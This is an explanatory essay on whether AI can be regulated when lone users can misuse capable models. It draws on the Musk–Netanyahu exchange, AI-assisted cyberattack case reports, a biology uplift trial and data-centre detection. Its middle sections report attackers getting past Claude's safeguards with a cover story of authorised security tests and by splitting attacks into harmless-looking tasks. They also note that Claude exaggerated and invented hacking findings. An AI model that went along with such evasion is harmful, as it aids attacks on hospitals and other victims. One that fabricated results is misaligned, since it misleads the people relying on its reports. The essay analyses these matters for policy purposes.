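# Can AI Be Regulated If One Person with Modest Resources Can Misuse a Capable Model?

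## What is the argument that AI is too widely available to regulate, and how did Musk answer it?

On 18 September 2023, Elon Musk discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in public with Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California. Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he had launched an AI company that summer. Netanyahu asked whether the world could police "runaway individuals" and other rogue actors who misused the technology. Musk said yes, at least for the most advanced systems, because building one takes so much money, electricity and hardware that nobody could hide it. Netanyahu's doubt about AI regulation is common, and so is Musk's reply, but the reply covers only part of the doubt.

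The doubt about whether AI can be regulated comes from the way AI systems are made. A model like the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To find useful values for them, a developer trains the model. Specialised chips process huge quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time. Training happens once for each model and takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Running the finished model to get outputs, which is called inference, takes very little compute per question. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its day, can therefore be very expensive to train even though each question costs almost nothing to answer.

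Who can run a model depends on who has the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send requests through accounts, which the developer can close. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them online, and from then on anyone with a suitable computer can run and alter the model without permission.

### The exchange

Netanyahu came to his question by first considering states. He thought like-minded countries could agree on a code of conduct, and rival powers might restrain one another through something like nuclear deterrence. In Rev's transcript of the conversation, *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism*, he says the most difficult problem is the actors neither arrangement would reach, which he lists as rogue states, crime syndicates, runaway corporations and runaway individuals. He pictured the individual as a man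 in a James Bond film who manufactures something terrible on an island, and added that such a man would need computation, big data, algorithms and "very able people".

Musk limited his yes to "digital super intelligence", his term for a system far more intelligent than the smartest human. In a film like *Terminator*, he said, the intelligence appears to be in the robot, but in reality it is in large data centres. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts of electricity gives off practically all of it as heat, which an infrared camera in orbit would detect. Musk allowed that someone might hide such a data centre at the bottom of the ocean, but otherwise it would need too much capital and power to be hidden somewhere small.

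Netanyahu then compared AI with nuclear weapons. To make a bomb, he said, a state needs nuclear scientists and plants to enrich uranium. The scientists fit in a room, but inspectors can trace the plants fairly well. He concluded that AI had "a definable universe, a small one actually, of capable actors", which allowed at least the hope of some controls. Musk agreed that this gave him some hope. He added that uranium can be detected by its radiation, and that a giant server centre is similarly hard to conceal.

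The point about able people is Netanyahu's too. Musk's own list of requirements was capital, power, computers, software and data. In the panel discussion that followed, Netanyahu attributed to him the view that builders need big data, big computational power and "the talent for creating the algorithms", according to the transcript in Rev's *AI Safety Panel*. Musk did not dispute this. On other occasions, he spoke about the scarcity of talent. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said AI firms would run short of talent, silicon and specialised chips, according to PYMNTS's *Musk’s Giant-Killing AI Project Is Starting Small With Huge Goals*. In April 2024 he called the competition for engineers "the craziest talent war I've ever seen". Fortune (2024), which reported the remark, also cited an estimate by Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks that perhaps a couple of hundred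 people in the world were highly qualified to train large language models. This scarcity does not imply that a frontier model takes a large team, since a team of five could still have the necessary skill.

### The argument in premises

Netanyahu's man on the island builds his own AI, but most of the worry about lone individuals concerns people who use a model someone else built. A lone individual here means one person, or a handful, with a budget of up to some tens of thousands of dollars and no data centre. Such a person can open an account with a provider or download a model's weights. The argument that AI is too widely available to regulate is about this kind of user, and it goes roughly as follows.

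1. Using a finished model is cheap and takes no special equipment.
2. Very many people can therefore use a capable model.
3. A few of them want to do serious harm, and the model improves their chances.
4. Regulators cannot watch all the users or pick out the dangerous ones beforehand.
5. So some harmful uses will get through, whatever rules a government imposes on the companies that build the models.

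Nobody seriously contests the claim about cost. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pointed out on the 2023 panel that anyone could use it for free to ask about anything. It is less clear that many users means many potential attackers, because an attacker may also need materials, patience and knowledge that the model does not supply. The argument therefore depends on what specialists call uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of doing something compared with the tools they had before. In computer crime the uplift may already be considerable. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the view of Zach Lewis, who is responsible for information security at a university in St. Louis, that AI lets malicious people carry out cyberattacks even if they know little about coding.

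The claim that nobody can watch the users is only partly true of hosted models, since every request passes through the provider's machines. Brockman said that when OpenAI first sold access to its models, it recorded everything so that it could check the logs if something looked suspicious. Customers hated this, and to win contracts the company had to promise some of them that it would delete their data at once, which left it unable to investigate their use afterwards. Brockman thought government could help by setting one rule for all providers, so that none could win business by monitoring less. With an open-weight model, there is no provider between the user and the model to record requests.

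A simple formula shows why the argument has force:

expected successful attacks per year = people able × share willing × chance of success

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten million people can use a model for some attack, one in a million of them tries each year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. That makes ten attempts a year and an average of one successful attack per decade. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 63%.

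If the model becomes cheaper and easier to use, so that 100 million people are able to attempt an attack instead of ten million, the expected number of successful attacks rises to one a year, although nobody has become more malicious. If the model also improves, so that one attempt in ten succeeds, the figure rises to ten a year, a hundred times the original number. Progress in AI increases two of the three factors. A government might influence the third, the share of people willing to attack, through deterrence or policing, but that share is already tiny and very hard to measure.

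Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a system monitored all ten million users and wrongly flagged only one harmless person in a thousand. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms to find at most ten people.

How much this matters depends on the damage from a single successful misuse, which the formula leaves out. One successful fraud per decade would do little damage compared with one engineered epidemic per decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed technologies that would let individuals cause mass destruction in his work on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". The argument is strongest for harms of that size, because a government cannot tolerate even a few failures to prevent them.

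For everything below that size, the conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The formula implies that rules will not eliminate attacks, but rules could still reduce their number, since halving any one factor halves the product. Governments regulate firearms and poisons even though some murderers still get hold of them. The fact that some attacks will get through would make regulation useless only if one success were intolerable or if rules on the builders had no effect on what users can do.

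### Building and using

Musk's reply is about people who build AI. It gives a decent reason to think that nobody can secretly create a digital superintelligence in a shed, since frontier training sites are the size he mentioned or larger. But an infrared camera that can find a 100-megawatt data centre can't help find a person with a laptop. Someone running an open-weight model at home on a 500-watt machine produces one two-hundred-thousandth of that heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Someone using a hosted model adds an imperceptible amount of heat to a building whose location is already known.

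Musk partly acknowledged this. Directly after agreeing with Netanyahu about the small number of capable actors, he said AI should be thought of as a spectrum, from simple programs that manage a calendar to intelligence beyond human comprehension. He described only "the very high level" as requiring massive power and being difficult to hide, and did not say where on the spectrum concealment becomes possible. This omission matters because a model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers need not be anywhere near superintelligent, and Musk's agreement with Netanyahu does not cover such a model.

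The uranium comparison breaks down at the same point. Controlling enrichment works because a kilogram of enriched uranium can be in only one place at a time, making another takes a plant, and an attacker who uses it up has to get more. Musk remarked in passing that "it's actually very easy to build nukes", which is roughly the orthodox view that getting enough of the material is the hard part. If training corresponds to enrichment, the weights correspond to the enriched uranium. But weights are a file that can be copied with almost no effort, is not used up by use, and gives off no radiation. The comparison holds fairly well as long as a developer keeps its weights on its own servers. Once the weights are public, inspecting the place where they were trained does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

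Musk's reply still has some bearing on the lone user. If few organisations can build a frontier model, a government knows whom to address, and those organisations decide whether to publish the weights, what requests their models refuse, and whom they accept as customers. Control over building models therefore gives a government some control over their use, though it mostly loses that control over a given model once the weights are released.

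Brockman came close to saying this on the panel. He wanted to treat the spread of existing AI, including open-source technology, separately from the coming generation of giant machines. He would promote the spread of existing AI and not "squelch" it, but he thought the giant machines needed international answers. This position is coherent as long as the freely spreading models remain harmless enough. Nobody on the stage discussed what should happen when they no longer were.

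### What Musk has said since

Musk had assumed before September 2023 that dangerous AI sits in a few large buildings. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) reports that in April of that year he told the television host Tucker Carlson that the government should have a contingency plan for cutting the power to server centres if software commands failed. Such a plan would work only if the model were running in places the government could identify. On the September panel he proposed a regulatory agency for AI, modelled on the American bodies that oversee food, drugs and aviation. A team would first gather insight, then propose rules, and finally there would be binding regulations.

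Musk discussed AI regulation on stage with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, on 2 November 2023, after a summit on AI safety. *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) opens with that remark and his view that having a referee is a good thing. Sunak also asked about bad actors who use open-source models, and the transcript in Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* gives Musk's answer. Musk said that open models tended to lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If AI improved fivefold or more each year, a model one year behind was five times worse, which "might be an OK situation". But he expected open models to approach human-level intelligence at some point and perhaps exceed it, and said, "I don't quite know what to do about it." He thought some amount of open source was inevitable and leaned slightly towards it because outsiders can at least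 look inside, although he conceded that they would see "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers".

Musk was franker here than he had been with Netanyahu, but he was wrong to take comfort from the lag. It keeps public models behind the best ones, but an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. On Musk's own figures, an open model reaches that level six to twelve months after the frontier does, however far the frontier has moved by then. The lag gives defenders useful time but no permanent protection.

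Musk's company, xAI, has since added to the supply of openly available models. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI was making Grok 2.5 open source while it was running around 200,000 high-end chips and Musk was aiming for the equivalent of 50 million within five years. xAI was as conspicuous as Musk had told Netanyahu the builder of such a model would be, but it still released the model for others to use.

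Musk's current position dates from an interview that *The Economist* recorded on 20 July 2026 and published three days later. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he wants the leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, to have a week or two to inspect one another's newest models before release and flag any risks to the US and Chinese governments. He also proposed that the companies hold a call every few weeks. Government would intervene only if a company failed to address a serious concern, which CNA quotes him as calling "the moment for government to step in". His reason, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, is that officials who lack deep technical understanding and do not work at the frontier can hardly judge whether a model is fit for release.

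This is a much smaller role for the state than the agency of 2023, and Musk's tone has changed too. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript of the interview, he says of AI progress, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," and doubts that anyone should press a stop button if one existed. Peer review would still go further than current practice. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities but do not show one another their unreleased models, and xAI is not a member.

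Most of the proposal still assumes that AI has only a few developers. Competitors can review one another's models only if there are few of them, and the threat of government action matters only to a company that the government can find and that has something to lose. The proposal could help prevent misuse by a lone user in the weeks before a model's release, when a rival's engineers might discover that the model would be of real help to an amateur attacker and warn against putting its weights on the internet. Once the weights are public, the proposal offers no further protection.

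Two of his other views in the same interview are hard to reconcile with it. He opposes efforts by some Trump administration officials to ban American companies from using Chinese models, because he thinks a ban would do little to stop the models' makers from winning the race. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, so those models would stay in general use whether or not anyone had reviewed them. He also expects China to overcome its shortage of advanced chips. The shortage exists because export restrictions keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips and which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Musk says China is "closer than most people realise" to solving the problem.

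A Chinese breakthrough in lithography would weaken the control that the United States and its allies have, through the chip supply, over who can build a frontier model. Training one would still be beyond a lone individual's budget. The infrared camera could still detect a new data centre in China, but that would not give anyone outside China a say in what happens there. Musk appears to accept this, since he includes the Chinese laboratories in his scheme. In 2023 he had already told Sunak that the whole AI safety effort was "pointless" unless China took part.

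## What harm can one person do with a capable model today?

The argument that AI is too widely available to regulate depends on the assumption that a model gives a lone individual dangerous abilities. This is now largely true for computer crime. By early 2026, people working alone or nearly alone were using commercial models to break into dozens or even hundreds of systems. The evidence is much weaker for biological weapons. In the largest public experiment, beginners with AI models completed a series of laboratory tasks no more often than beginners with only internet access. A model can produce the text and code that make up almost all of a break-in, but making a pathogen also takes supplies, equipment and someone who can do the bench work properly.

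### Computer crime

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can examine what users asked for and what the model did in response, so it can see an attack unusually closely. But it sees only what people do with Claude, and it can describe only the attackers it caught.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, by Anthropic's count. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer by itself, to find ways in, collect passwords, copy files and go through the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and threatened to publish the files. Anthropic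 does not report what anyone paid.

This operator was probably not a beginner. Claude worked from a standing file of the operator's preferred techniques that also contained a cover story about authorised security tests. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge, as quoted by OODA Loop, that a single individual could now do what would otherwise have taken "maybe a team", but he was talking about attackers who were already sophisticated.

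Another case in the same report involves someone with much less skill. By January 2025, a seller based in Britain was advertising ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes that the seller could not have written the encryption, or the parts that evade security software, without Claude. The case shows that an unskilled person can make and market a capable product, but Anthropic gives no count of victims, so it is unclear how much damage the ransomware did.

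The best example of a fairly unskilled attacker reaching many victims comes from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. According to its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These firewalls sit between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS thinks the attacker was probably one person or a small group seeking money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which wrote most of the tools and planned the attacks step by step. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including passwords, and asked how to get further in.

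The attacker got in because the firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step. AWS did not observe the attacker exploiting flaws in the firewalls themselves. AI made it practical for one person to find and break into such firewalls in dozens of countries.

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. It could judge this because the attacker had left attack plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against targets that had installed their updates or closed the relevant connections. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but could not fix a failed attack or think of another approach, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

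The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations owned several of them. AWS confirms deeper damage, such as the theft of complete password databases, only at "multiple organizations". The attacker also went after backup servers, which criminals often do before they lock a victim's files, but AWS reports no ransom demand. AWS sells security services and recommends several of them in the same post, which is a reason to discount some of the language about an "assembly line for cybercrime", but hardly a reason to doubt the attacker's own notes.

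Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more damaging case. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The activist combined this with older leaks and published a dark web service where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name. Anthropic says one person built the entire platform.

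Anthropic presents this as AI making a "low-level" activist the equal of a professional hacking group. That is hard to verify because nobody knows what the activist could have done without a model. The activist had built a program that searched for other people's exposed API keys, which are passwords that let software use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. This suggests some programming ability or more help from a model. The campaign ran for a month on stolen keys, so the activist did not pay for the AI, and the traffic looked as if it came from legitimate customers.

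These cases show that the formula for expected attacks is incomplete, because it assumes each attacker makes only one attempt. The activist made 42, and about one in three succeeded. In computer crime, a model therefore increases a fourth factor, the number of attempts per person, which could grow a good deal without any new attackers.

Small groups benefit too. Anthropic also caught a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted about fifty organisations and included at least two undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, so they were not novices. Anthropic treats the operation as espionage, so the group may not have been acting privately either.

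All the hacking in the 2026 report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models at the time. The cases therefore show what people did with less capable models.

### How typical are these cases?

Companies publish their most striking cases, so a larger sample is useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may account for part of the rise, as the paper acknowledges. The score also measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack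 worked.

Most of these users wanted help preparing for an attack. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and these tended to have the highest scores. The activist who got into 14 organisations therefore belongs to a small minority, though Guru and colleagues saw more low- and medium-skilled users attempting live operations in the second half of the year.

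Users' skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score, at 0.28 where 1 is a perfect correlation. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so beginners now attempt nearly as many techniques as experts. But they don't necessarily succeed, as the FortiGate attacker's notes show.

### A state-backed campaign for comparison

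Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how GTG-1002, a group the company attributes to the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

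The lone activist's success rate was apparently higher, but the two rates are hard to compare because an intelligence service wants particular targets, which are often well defended, while someone looking for any victim can pick a poorly defended one. The state's resources were evident in the choice of targets, the custom system that divided each attack into harmless-looking tasks, and the other teams that apparently took over the access once the group had gained it. Even so, the hacking tools were mostly free and available to anyone.

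Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the group had to check everything. An experienced team can do that quickly, but a beginner may not know what to check. Even so, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download ready-made software for running AI hacking agents.

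### A simulated attack

Cases show what people have already done, usually some months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what the newest models can do by running them against practice networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps from start to complete takeover. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

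With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could alone be luck. But AISI also found that the newer version solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

A practice network differs from a real one in ways that mostly favour the attacker. AISI's had no security staff or monitoring, so the model faced no consequences for clumsy steps that would have raised an alarm at a bank. The builders also made sure that a complete attack route existed. A real network may have none, which is roughly what the FortiGate attacker concluded about one well-protected victim. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes that the model cannot reliably attack hardened networks on its own. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

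Many real networks are not hardened, however, and the FortiGate attacker needed far fewer than 32 flawless steps to enter one. An attacker who breaks into three companies out of ten has done well if nobody traces the failed attempts. But a lone individual could not buy access to the model AISI tested, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the wider public while it studied the model's hacking abilities. The score matters less to this argument than how soon models that anyone can download will have comparable abilities.

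### Propaganda and conventional weapons

In other fields, models help one person produce things without giving that person the means to use them. Anthropic removed an account that it traced to a French advertising agency. The account had supplied roughly 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone read them. A company ran this operation, though one person could presumably have run the same software. Among the influence campaigns that Anthropic studied, those with the largest real audiences had state broadcasters carrying their material.

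Weapons need hardware as well as software, and the people whom Anthropic caught using Claude to write weapons software already had equipment and relevant expertise, so none of them was a lone amateur. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, which they test-fired. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Freelancers in Russia who wanted to build a swarm of attack drones got as far as simulations and code running on real circuit boards.

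### Biology

An experiment offers better evidence on biology than a set of cases because it can show what people would have achieved without the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked.

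For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the result. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

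The preregistered main outcome was completing three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seem to have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without did, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

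Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but AI may have somewhat reduced a person's chances of success or more than doubled them. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of nearly every task.

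This result is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist within weeks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% for the group with models and 12% for the group without, but both groups did far worse.

The trial does not show that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but only nine people succeeded, too few for a trial of that size to detect a difference reliably. By their own calculation, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing the central tasks. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet finished, and misuse can be a serious problem even if only a small share of people succeed.

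The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a lone attacker by supplying the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplifying some tasks and letting people do them separately. Other features of the trial made it harder, such as the eight-week limit and the ban on studying the subject at home. Four in ten of the people with models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, and newer models may do better. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board, although the researchers say funders had no authority over the design.

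Anthropic's judgement has changed since the trial. It says its tests showed that 2025 models, including one the participants used, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models. In June 2026, it said in the system card (safety document) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". It still judged the model to be below its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

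The warning is about "well-resourced" organisations, which already have trained staff, equipment and money, and which save time when a model reads the literature or plans an experiment. It is compatible with the experimental evidence, which concerns beginners. Neither is much help in judging the risk from a person in between, such as a trained biologist acting alone with access to someone else's laboratory. That person already has the hand skills that most of the participants failed to master, and might gain more from a model than any novice.

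All five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In one, filters blocked a bird flu researcher's work on stronger models, leaving only weaker ones, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for work on poxviruses in about an hour. Two concerned venoms and toxins, which are closer to chemical weapons, and the researchers presented the work as largely medical. The absence of amateurs is weak evidence that none has tried, because Anthropic chose notable cases and a model would probably have refused a crude request.

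### What still limits one person

The premise that a capable model makes one person more dangerous holds best for computer crime and for making fake sexual images of real people, which takes almost no skill. It also holds for writing propaganda, but less for conventional weapons, where software is only one part. It is weakest for biological and chemical weapons, at least for a beginner. This order is nearly the reverse of the order of severity. Most of the harms that one person can now cause with a model fall well short of mass casualties, which still require much that a model can't supply.

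Materials are the hardest obstacle to overcome. The trial's participants had a stocked laboratory, but a person acting alone would have to obtain the supplies and equipment without attracting attention. Computer crime has no comparable obstacle, and the French-speaking activist did not need to buy computing power.

Tacit skill, the know-how people acquire through practice, may be a less durable barrier. Nine of 153 novices completed the central tasks in eight weeks, and better models, video guidance or machines that do the laboratory handling could raise that number. In computer crime, the equivalent skill is knowing what to do when the plan fails. The FortiGate attacker lacked it, and the models available in early 2026 did not make up for it.

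A criminal who wants money also has to collect it. Bitcoin payments leave a public record, and the exchanges that turn Bitcoin into ordinary currency often ask for identification. A model can help a little with this problem but cannot remove it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor who used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces and pass the identity checks. An activist who only wants to expose people does not face this problem.

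Attackers who delegate the technical work to a model still risk getting caught through ordinary mistakes, such as leaving their plans on an open server. One French-speaking data thief in Anthropic's report exposed their own server's address and several passwords. But finding an attacker's files does not guarantee an arrest. AWS shared its findings with partners and helped organisations disrupt the FortiGate campaign, but it did not name the attacker. The prospect of arrest also does little to deter someone who is beyond the reach of the victims' police, or who expects to die in the attack.

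## Could one person build a frontier model?

None of the attackers described so far built the model they used. Musk's reply implies that they could not have, and current figures support him. The largest recent training runs took roughly ten thousand times as much computing as one person could pay for. But some companies with about a hundred million dollars have come fairly close to the frontier, in certain cases with help from someone else's frontier model.

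### Chips and money

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on about 100,000 Nvidia chips in Abilene, Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is an outside estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the hours and by a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. A 90-day run would use 216 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, someone with $50,000 could rent 20,000, less than one ten-thousandth of that amount.

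Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, reached a similar figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It estimates that training took 246 million hours on H100s, an older Nvidia chip, and cost $490 million.

Most of the Astra estimate covers only the final run, which produces the model the company releases. Before that, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, and many of them fail. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is text that models generate to train other models.

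Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining on a podcast that developers want to be sure their method is right before they make the large bet on a final training run. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of R&D compute to final-run compute, a final run costing $500 million to $1 billion would require $5 billion to $10 billion of R&D compute, although the ratio may well have changed since.

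Development spending can rise even when the final training run gets smaller. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising at the time, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025.

Companies some way behind the frontier spend far less. Denain and Wu examined the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which reported spending $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute over twelve months. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's spending and 12% of Z.ai's, so each company spent roughly $30 million on the runs behind its released models. The error margins are wide, and a single video model accounts for much of MiniMax's 23%. MiniMax's annual R&D compute spending was still more than 2,800 times an individual's $50,000 budget.

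The leading developers are also getting harder to catch. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That total includes serving customers as well as research. At that rate, $50,000 would cover about 40 seconds of spending.

### Power

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by Musk's group of companies, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

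A home computer with a powerful graphics card draws about one kilowatt, so Colossus 2 can draw as much power as 946,000 of them. Training Grok 4 consumed an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, and a home computer would need about 35,000 years to use that much electricity. The real gap is larger, because home hardware does less computing per unit of electricity and has too little memory to train a model of that size.

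A training run usually needs only part of a site. Infobae's figures imply that Astra's run drew around 300 megawatts, including cooling. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts on the same assumptions. Building a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that energy made up 2 to 6% of the cost of developing the models it studied. Electricity matters to Musk's argument mainly because its use is hard to conceal.

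### People

Near the time of Musk's conversation with Netanyahu, the leading laboratories were small companies. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic, which had 85 at the start of the same year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past twelve months, which implies that its staff has since grown to roughly 5,000. Many of them sell the product, run the business or deal with governments, so considerably fewer build models.

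DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shows how small a capable team can be. The December 2024 technical report on its V3 model lists roughly 200 contributors, some of whom labelled data or handled business matters. Even so, no individual could pay a team of that size.

Staff account for a substantial share of the cost. In the 2024 study, they made up 29 to 49% of development costs when their pay in company shares was counted, and computing hardware made up 47 to 64%. Without the shares, staff made up 19 to 33%. Those figures describe older models, and spending on compute has grown very quickly since. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of newer accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from other expenses, but together they came to about $2.9 billion in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion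 for R&D compute.

### How outsiders find a large site

Musk proposed finding data centers by their heat, which is one of several signs that can reveal them. Epoch AI identifies candidate sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. It then examines each one using satellite photographs, building permits and company documents, and sometimes drone or thermal images.

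Cooling equipment reveals the most about a site's power. A site needs chillers and cooling towers in proportion to its power, and these are usually visible from above, so analysts can measure them and estimate the megawatts. When analysts know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip, which is more reliable. Epoch AI says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

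The method also works at a distance. Epoch AI estimates the power of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 it lowered this estimate from 184 megawatts and cut its count of the site's main chip from 118,000 to about 105,000. These estimates are too imprecise to enforce an exact limit, but they are easily good enough to show that the site exists and is far smaller than Colossus 2.

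Other records also help reveal a large site. It normally needs a connection to the electricity grid, which the utility has to plan years ahead. Some builders will avoid that step. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would run their own off-grid power supply. These would need no grid application, but a power station next to the data centre is no easier to hide. Chip purchases leave records too. Few companies make the chips and each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, so an order for 100,000 is worth billions and shows up in the seller's accounts.

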